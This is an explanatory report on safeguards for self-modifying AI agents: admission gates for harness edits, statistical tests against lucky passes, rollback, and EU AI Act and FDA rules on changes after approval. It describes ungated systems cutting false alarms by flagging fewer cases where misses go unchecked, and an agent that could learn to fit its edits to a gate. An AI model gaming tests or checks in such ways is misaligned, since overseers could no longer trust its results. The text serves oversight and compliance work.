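### Fixing in advance what may change

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) takes the restrictive approach for AI agents that process credit applications. The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the harness, meaning the instructions and code around the model, may change. Unlike a change to millions of weights, an edit to the harness gives an examiner a readable difference between two texts, which can be recorded with its cause, a test result and an earlier version to return to.

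In the simulated task, the agent checks alerts about people who own part of a company, for example that an owner is a politician or has had bad press. It must flag a case if the type of alert counts and the person's stake is at least 25 per cent. Then the regulator reinterprets the rule. In one scenario the threshold rises, and in another some types of alert stop counting. In a third, the stake must be calculated along the whole chain of ownership, so someone who owns 40 per cent of a firm that owns half of the company has a 20 per cent stake. In every scenario, the old harness then raises too many false alarms.

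The system may only add or remove one type of alert, raise the threshold by 5 to 25 percentage points, or lower it by 5 to 15. If it fails to fix a kind of error three rounds in a row, it may also replace the whole check with another from a small library.

Every edit has to pass an admission gate, a fixed set of tests that a self-proposed change must pass before it takes effect. The gate runs the edit on stored cases, relabelled under the new rule. Let n be the number of cases in which the targeted kind of error is possible, b the number the edit corrects and c the number it newly gets wrong. The edit must satisfy

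(b − c)/n − 1.96 × √( (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ ) > 0,

which means that the improvement is larger than chance would plausibly produce. It must also turn no more than 0.5 per cent of all previously correct answers wrong.

One rejected edit shows why the gate needs both tests. The system proposed to stop counting formal designations, the most serious-sounding type of alert. Among 4,561 cases that didn't need a flag, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points (margin of error 0.7). But it also made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong, or 12.9 per cent, because the agent would clear people it should flag. The system later replaced the check with one that calculates the effective stake. The gate accepted that edit because it cut false alarms by 26.3 points and made only 0.31 per cent of the correct answers wrong.

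Akhtyamov compared 90 runs with the gate to 90 in which the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases.

| | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on reserved cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of cases missed | 0 | 49 |

Of the rejected edits, 5,640 showed no significant improvement and 1,665 broke too many correct answers. At medium severity, the gated system cut the false-alarm rate from 27–37 per cent to about 2 per cent, while the share of missed cases stayed at about 2 per cent. Without the gate, the system often reduced false alarms by flagging fewer cases. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so the system received no feedback on most of the cases it missed.

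The gate logs each decision, including rejections, before a change takes effect. Every record contains a code calculated from the previous record, so an auditor can detect if somebody removes or reorders records. All 43,814 records in the experiments passed this check. The log covers changes to the harness but not the provider's updates to the underlying model, which may also change how the agent behaves. Akhtyamov argues that documenting the permitted edits and the gate before launch would help a company have later edits treated under the legal category of pre-determined changes.

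The contrast with the ungated runs is convincing, but the zero in the table is weak evidence. The reserved cases came from the same stream as the gate's own, so an edit that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The simulation also used a random search to propose edits, not a language model, and the library already held the right replacement. An agent writing free text could propose kinds of harmful changes that this gate has not been tested on.

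People also have to supply the new rule. When the gate used cases labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that made exactly the correct edit. If a compliance officer writes the new rule incorrectly, the system will adapt to the incorrect rule.

### Trials, rollback and fallback

A gate tests a change on stored cases, which may differ from the cases the system handles next. Engineers can add safeguards that work on live traffic.

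| Safeguard | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | The new version receives copies of real requests, but nobody uses its answers | Crashes, delays and wrong answers on current inputs | Effects that depend on how people or other systems respond |
| Staged release | A small share of users gets the new version first | Real responses, while few people are affected | Rare faults, and faults that appear only at full load |
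| Automatic rollback | The old version returns when a measurement crosses a limit | Clear deterioration soon after a change | Harm that nobody measures or that has already happened |
| Fallback controller | A simple, verified program takes over | Failure to find an acceptable configuration | Dangers that don't trigger it |

Shadow traffic suits the shop's fraud model, because the shop can compare the two versions' results on the same payments. It doesn't suit the planner, because nobody can measure how fast customers would get their pages with eight servers while the shop is running on seven. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the old and new versions of an agent work on the same tasks with matching random settings and separate copies of the files. Matching the conditions removes some of the luck from the comparison.

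Staged release catches common faults quickly but takes longer to catch rare ones. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and gives 5 per cent of customers the new version, that version handles about 700 orders in a week. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 has about an even chance of not appearing in that time.

Automatic rollback works only for actions that the system can undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it. A draft record is easy to change, but a payment or a submitted filing may need a formal cancellation or an appeal. An agent can therefore write drafts first and commit them later, which leaves time to detect a fault. Rollback also requires the old version to still be acceptable. After the regulator's reinterpretation in the credit study, returning to the old harness would bring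 back the false alarms.

A fallback controller can be simple enough to verify completely because it doesn't have to perform well. Stopping the underwater vehicle and skipping a trade are such fallbacks. The nuclear robot in Abeywickrama and colleagues' example has a controller with three states. The robot patrols normally, slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and halts if it passes a higher one. While slowed or halted, the robot ignores its operator's commands so that nobody can override it unsafely.

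This controller depends on the radiation sensor and would never trigger if the sensor were stuck at a low reading. The robot also halts where it measured the high dose, and someone then has to retrieve it. The shop can't simply stop, so its best fallback may be a fixed configuration, such as twelve servers with light pages, which is expensive and plain but likely to handle most surges.

### Correct proofs about the wrong model

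ENTRUST proves that a configuration meets its requirements in the model. In the vehicle case study, the monitor reacts only to changes in how often a sensor takes measurements. If algae covered a sensor so that it returned wrong values at the normal rate, the model would stay the same. PRISM would still compute more than 20 accurate measurements, and the assurance case would include that result even though it was false.

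The engineers' first reply is to keep correcting the model from observations. A common method treats the initial estimate p₀ as if it came from n₀ earlier observations. After n new ones with f failures, the updated estimate is

p = (n₀p₀ + f) / (n₀ + n).

Suppose the failure rate of the shop's usual payment server has risen from 8 to 11 per cent, and 55 of the next 500 payments fail. If the system gives its old estimate of 8 per cent the weight of 1,000 payments, its new estimate is 9 per cent. Backup B, which fails 10 per cent of the time, then seems to bring lost payments to 0.9 per cent, within the owner's limit of 1 per cent. If the old estimate has the weight of only 100 payments, the new one is 10.5 per cent, and the system correctly rejects B. Giving old data less weight makes the system react faster to real changes, but also react more to chance.

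The initial estimate therefore matters, but experts find it hard to supply. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot. An expert may not know how often the robot fails to close its gripper on a fruit, but she may know from 200 earlier missions that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average. The paper's method, EPIK, searches for the model parameters that best reproduce such observations, then uses those parameters to predict unrecorded properties, such as energy use.

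However, different parameters can produce the same observation. If the robot never retries, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time whether it positions itself perfectly but drops one fruit in five, or fails to position itself one time in five but never drops a fruit. The robot would use different amounts of energy in these two cases, and a second observation, such as the average time, helps to tell them apart. Neither EPIK nor continual updating can add a hazard that the model leaves out, so a company still needs monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens.

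### Passing the gate by luck

An agent that proposes enough changes will eventually get a useless one through a gate. If it makes 1,600 useless proposals and the gate has a 5 per cent chance of admitting each one by mistake, about 80 will pass. The problem gets worse if the agent learns from its scores, because its later proposals can fit the peculiarities of the test cases.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a system accepts changes that don't really improve it, using a forest-cover classification task. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every method reused the same 2,000 test cases. Over 30 runs, a rule that kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement on separate data.

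Their reply, REUSE, returns only the decision to admit or reject, never the score. It also divides the permitted chance of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred, so the required evidence rises steeply. If the total permitted chance is 5 per cent and half of it goes to the test, a change in the first round passes if the new version wins 11 of the tasks on which the two versions differ and loses none. In round 100, after three admissions, a change would need 53 wins and no losses. REUSE admitted only about 96 changes over the 30 runs, and all of them were real improvements.

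Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a less strict standard, which limits the share of bad changes among those admitted. Across six combinations of task and model, an average of 46 per cent of the changes that a simple gate admitted were not improvements, compared with 3 per cent for their gate, TRUST. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With the settings they used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of admitted changes will make the agent worse by 10 percentage points or more.

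These false admissions did little damage to the final results. In the forest task, the simple gate improved accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the simple gate finished only about one point behind TRUST on average. A company that cares only about the end result may not need a strict gate. But an assurance case has to cover every version that was in service, so the difference between 75 bad changes and none matters.

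Akhtyamov's gate doesn't correct for repeated attempts, although the system made an average of 83 proposals per run against the same cases. The random search couldn't adapt to the gate because it learned nothing from its rejections, but a language model that could read the log and the reasons in it might. The agent should therefore have no access to the log that auditors use, or the gate should use fresh cases. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent withdrew one of its own edits after the edit improved results on its usual tests but not on held-out tasks.

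Quality can also decline even if every test result is correct. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied gates that compare each update only with the last approved version and allow a small loss. In one simulation, the gate allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points in both the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy ones it clears. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was within the limit, but after 20 approvals both measures would be 12.5 points lower.

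A system can get steadily worse through a series of individually approved updates, a problem known as bio-creep, a term from drug trials. One proposed remedy is to compare each update with all previously approved versions. Assurance cases need the same precaution. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims that compare a new version with the prior one, and a chain of such claims could hide a steady decline. Comparing against every earlier version prevents this only while the data stay similar. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual error guarantees fail when the data shift, which is when a self-adaptive system most needs to change.

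### What narrow limits give up

Strict gates also reject good changes. TRUST admitted only 11 to 21 per cent of the proposals that would have improved the agent, compared with 38 to 60 per cent for the simple gate. It still finished slightly ahead on average, so those rejections did little harm overall. One of the older statistical gates in the same comparison admitted no changes in any run, which prevented any harm to the agent but also any improvement.

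In the hardest version of the credit study's ownership scenario, the gate rejected the correct edit 24 times. The simulation made the agent err at random in 2 per cent of cases, and the edit changed so many decisions that chance alone pushed it over the limit of 0.5 per cent. Only five of the ten runs recovered, and the average false-alarm rate stayed at 18 per cent. With the limit at 1 per cent, all ten recovered and the gate admitted no harmful edits. Akhtyamov plans to adjust the limit to the amount of random error expected in the cases that an edit affects.

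A better limit can't help if the necessary change isn't on the list of permitted edits. Akhtyamov accepts this as the right tradeoff in regulated lending and leaves such changes to engineers. The company's losses then depend on how quickly it calls them. At medium severity, the gated system made fewer extra errors while adapting than a manual update that arrived 2,000 cases after the rule changed, for example 82 compared with 295 when the threshold rose. In the hardest ownership scenario, it made more, 500 compared with 408. The 2,000-case delay is an assumption, but whatever the actual delay, a company can reduce its losses by having the gate alert an engineer after a set number of rejections.

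## What the law requires of systems that change after approval

The company assessed one version of its credit system before launch. When a gate keeps rejecting an edit that the system needs, the engineer who takes over has to solve the technical problem and also know which later versions that assessment still legally covers.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" systems that change after approval. Some high-risk systems are part of products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and must show that it meets them in a conformity assessment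 before the system goes into service.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance harder than expected.

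### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits well enough to notice malfunctions. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article's 2024 text.

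Suppose the online shop starts letting customers pay in instalments and builds a model to recommend who may do so. That is credit scoring, so the model is high-risk. (The shop's fraud model isn't, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection.) An employee who can only click "confirm" doesn't satisfy Article 14, because the article requires a person who can override the system, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

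The duty of human oversight is still fairly flexible. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the people overseeing the system need only be given abilities that are "appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a person doesn't have to approve every action in advance. It also concludes that the provider's risk analysis determines how much oversight is needed, and that reviewing actions afterwards isn't enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk.

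Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have blocked every dangerous command but approved most of them.

### When a changed system becomes a new one

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" of a system already in service. The definition amounts to this:

substantial = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed).

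A change is "unplanned" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The same paragraph exempts systems that continue to learn if their changes are pre-determined, meaning that the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The test comes from EU product law. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the Blue Guide, the official guide to that law, doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A new assessment may therefore be less work than it sounds. For credit scoring, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body. The shop would decide both whether its change was substantial and whether the changed system passed, although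 the authorities could later disagree.

The Act doesn't make clear how much a change must affect a system's compliance to count as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) covers unplanned changes where compliance "is affected", while Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it. Under the recital's wording, almost any unplanned retraining could count, since retraining may always shift accuracy. Schnurr suggests asking whether performance, bias or robustness has changed significantly. In June 2026, the European Commission was still working on guidelines.

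### Three updates to a credit-scoring system

Suppose the shop's assessment provides for retraining every three months on the latest two years of applications. Each new version must predict defaults about as well as the assessed version, and its approval rate for each age group must stay within 3 percentage points of the assessed version's rate.

| Update | New assessment? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
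| Scheduled retraining, with results inside the limits | Probably not | Whether the limits cover everything that matters |
| Customers' bank transactions as a new data source | Probably, unless the plan covered them | How specific the plan must be |
| An agent rewriting its own instructions | Probably, if it can write whatever it likes | Whether a plan can cover edits that nobody has written yet |

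Ferrario and Hatherley give periodic retraining within defined limits as an example of a pre-determined change. Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification, so it hardly matters if a lawyer objects that a model frozen for three months between retrainings doesn't "continue to learn".

Whether the exemption applies depends more on the new version's results. Suppose it predicts defaults better but approves 57 per cent of applicants under 25, compared with 62 per cent for the assessed version. That change in approvals is outside the plan, so the shop can't rely on the exemption. It can discard the new version, which an admission gate could do automatically, or examine whether the change is substantial.

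Bank transactions would give the model new information, such as what an applicant spends on rent, gambling or medicine. The model's purpose stays the same, so the question is whether the new data affect compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley list new data sources among the changes that may require a new assessment. In Schnurr's closest example, a retailer feeds attendance records and performance reviews into a hiring tool, adds video analysis and starts using the tool for promotions. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, but the example doesn't show whether new data alone would be.

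The shop could have named bank transactions in its original plan, along with the tests they would have to pass. A plan that allowed "any additional data" would be much harder to defend, because nobody can assess the risks of data the plan doesn't identify.

For the third update, suppose an agent collects applicants' documents, recommends decisions, and can edit its own instructions. It adds "treat irregular income as a warning sign", which lowers freelancers' scores even though the underlying language model hasn't changed. If the assessment didn't provide for such edits, this one is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr counts instructions that give a system new capabilities among the changes that can alter its risks.

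The law is less clear when every edit must pass a gate that the provider described in advance. Akhtyamov argues that such edits could count as pre-determined. This is plausible for an edit that raises a threshold by 5 to 25 points, because the provider can test the whole range before launch. If the edit is free text, the provider has fixed how it will test the edit but not what the edit will say. A court could decide either way on whether such a change is "pre-determined".

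### The FDA's change control plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a similar exemption. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier form with two parts, one for the expected changes and one for the methods of controlling them. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three:

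- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release each update and tell users about it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for two more makes of scanner. In the protocol, the manufacturer would state how many scans it needs from each make and what share of strokes the software must detect. In the impact assessment, it would consider whether the retrained software might miss more strokes on the old scanners. The plan could not include detecting tumours, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

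FDA staff review this plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the shop assesses its own. The FDA also asks about the combined effect of the changes, which the AI Act's definition doesn't mention. But the manufacturer has to estimate that effect before making any of the changes, so the plan can't rule out the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

### Whether small changes add up to a different system

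In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) gives the example of hospital software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists the system is still the same, but many clinicians believe it is substantially different and want a full reassessment.

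Ferrario proposes comparing three things at two dates: the system's function, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and how well it meets those requirements. It remains the same system only if all three match. Unless the original plan provided for the fairness constraints and explanations, they changed the requirements, so the triage software is no longer the same system. The clinicians can use these criteria to argue about whether the software has changed, instead of relying on a feeling that it has.

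However, the third comparison can miss a gradual decline because it groups performance into levels, which are meant to keep minor fluctuations from causing repeated reviews. In Ferrario and Hatherley's illustration, the boundaries are at accuracies of 0.68 and 0.90. A system that slips from 0.99 to 0.91 over eight updates stays at the top level, while one that slips from 0.905 to 0.895 drops a level.

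Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. The argument against assessing each update is that AI systems need frequent maintenance, and companies may stop improving them if each improvement could require a new assessment. The periodic check would also raise compliance costs.

The shop's plan avoids part of the problem because it compares each new version with the assessed one, although such limits protect only the properties someone chose to measure. Article 3(23) supports this comparison by referring to the initial assessment, but it doesn't explain how to treat a series of changes.

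Permitted changes can also affect other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's software estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another vendor's software uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If some of them now get a lower risk score, the ward software will wait longer before raising an alarm, although nobody has changed that software. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the first vendor's software, but the hospital's combined system has changed.

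A related problem arises when copies of a system change separately. In Ferrario's triage example, the provider has licensed its software to twelve institutions. If a fault appears in one hospital's modified copy, the authorities must decide whether the other eleven copies also need correcting. Ferrario argues that the Act gives them no explicit test for whether two copies are the same system.

### Whether behaviour at run time counts as modification

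An agent can change its behaviour without any update. Suppose the shop's credit agent keeps notes between cases and records that applicants from a certain district often miss payments. The next applicant from that district gets a worse recommendation, although the model, code and instructions are the same. This could count as a modification of the system or as the system working as designed.

According to Nannini and colleagues, whether a change is a substantial modification depends on what the provider anticipated. Choosing from a documented set of tools or using information from the current session isn't one if the provider tested and recorded that behaviour. Learning that changes the model's weights may be one, unless the initial assessment covered it. The hardest cases are agents whose behaviour drifts in unexpected ways, for instance through lasting memory or new combinations of tools.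 The note about the district is one of these cases unless the provider assessed what such notes could do.

Nannini and colleagues argue that product law was designed for separate software updates and fits continuous change badly. Under the Blue Guide, the test is whether an update changed the product in a way that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, whether it changed the hazard or raised the risk, and whether somebody then supplied the modified product or put it into service. The agent's notes accumulate every day, and nobody supplies anything new. If every note counted as a modification, the shop might need a new assessment every day. If none did, the rule would never apply, even if the agent ended up making quite different decisions from the ones the shop assessed.

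One practical proposal is to treat the agent's state as a version of the software. The provider saves the agent's memory, tools and rules at intervals, compares its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and investigates when the difference passes a threshold. These records are needed to tell a real change in behaviour from random variation.

They conclude that companies can't lawfully put high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. The Act requires such agents to be accurate and to allow human oversight, and a provider that can't trace its agent's behaviour can't show that it meets either requirement. This holds however "modification" is defined. They wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus, so for credit scoring the conclusion now applies from December 2027.

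A system can also stop meeting the requirements without being modified. A frozen credit model, for example, may become inaccurate if the economy changes, and the provider's duty to monitor it after launch still applies. So even if an agent's notes don't count as modifications, the shop would still have to check their effects.

A general office assistant isn't normally high-risk, but Schnurr notes that an agent with broad access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, but in this case nobody decided to change the purpose. Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission for guidance on who is responsible.

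### How anyone could test that oversight works

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing oversight under Article 14. One is a checklist, with which an auditor asks whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias, and has a stop button. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for providers. A company can use such questions to collect evidence and to find out what it doesn't know about a model it bought. But an overseer who has been trained and has a stop button can still approve every wrong recommendation.

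The other way is an experiment that measures how many errors overseers catch. The shop could give its employee 1,000 applications, 50 of them with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If she catches 30, the estimated rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. At five minutes per application, the test takes 83 hours. Langer and colleagues ask whether companies should repeat such tests after updates or changes of staff. Repeating this test after each quarterly retraining would take 333 hours a year, and an agent that rewrote its instructions every day would change again before the test was finished.

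One compromise would be to repeat the experiment only when a new version changes more than a set share of recommendations, which is also when update opacity is likely to be worst.

The shop would still need a pass mark, and Article 14 doesn't specify whether catching 60 per cent of errors is effective oversight. It may also be unclear what counts as an error. The shop never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer.

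Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, doubts that regulators can verify people's ability to oversee a system at all, because that ability doesn't show in the system's output and declines when the system works well. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. But that study and Anthropic's experiment show that researchers can measure at least part of the ability if they have the time and know the right answers.

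Bauer's alternative is a contract in which the provider promises to pay its client if human oversight fails. A provider with capable overseers can afford to promise more, so clients can learn something about the overseers from the amount that they can't learn from a training certificate. The amount must also allow for failures that the client can't prove. If a failure costs 10,000 euros and the client can prove half of such failures, the provider must promise 20,000 euros to cover the loss on average. Some courts won't enforce payments far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as a reason to enforce them. The provider would also pay the company that bought the system, not a person wrongly refused credit by an inattentive overseer, because that person isn't a party to the contract.
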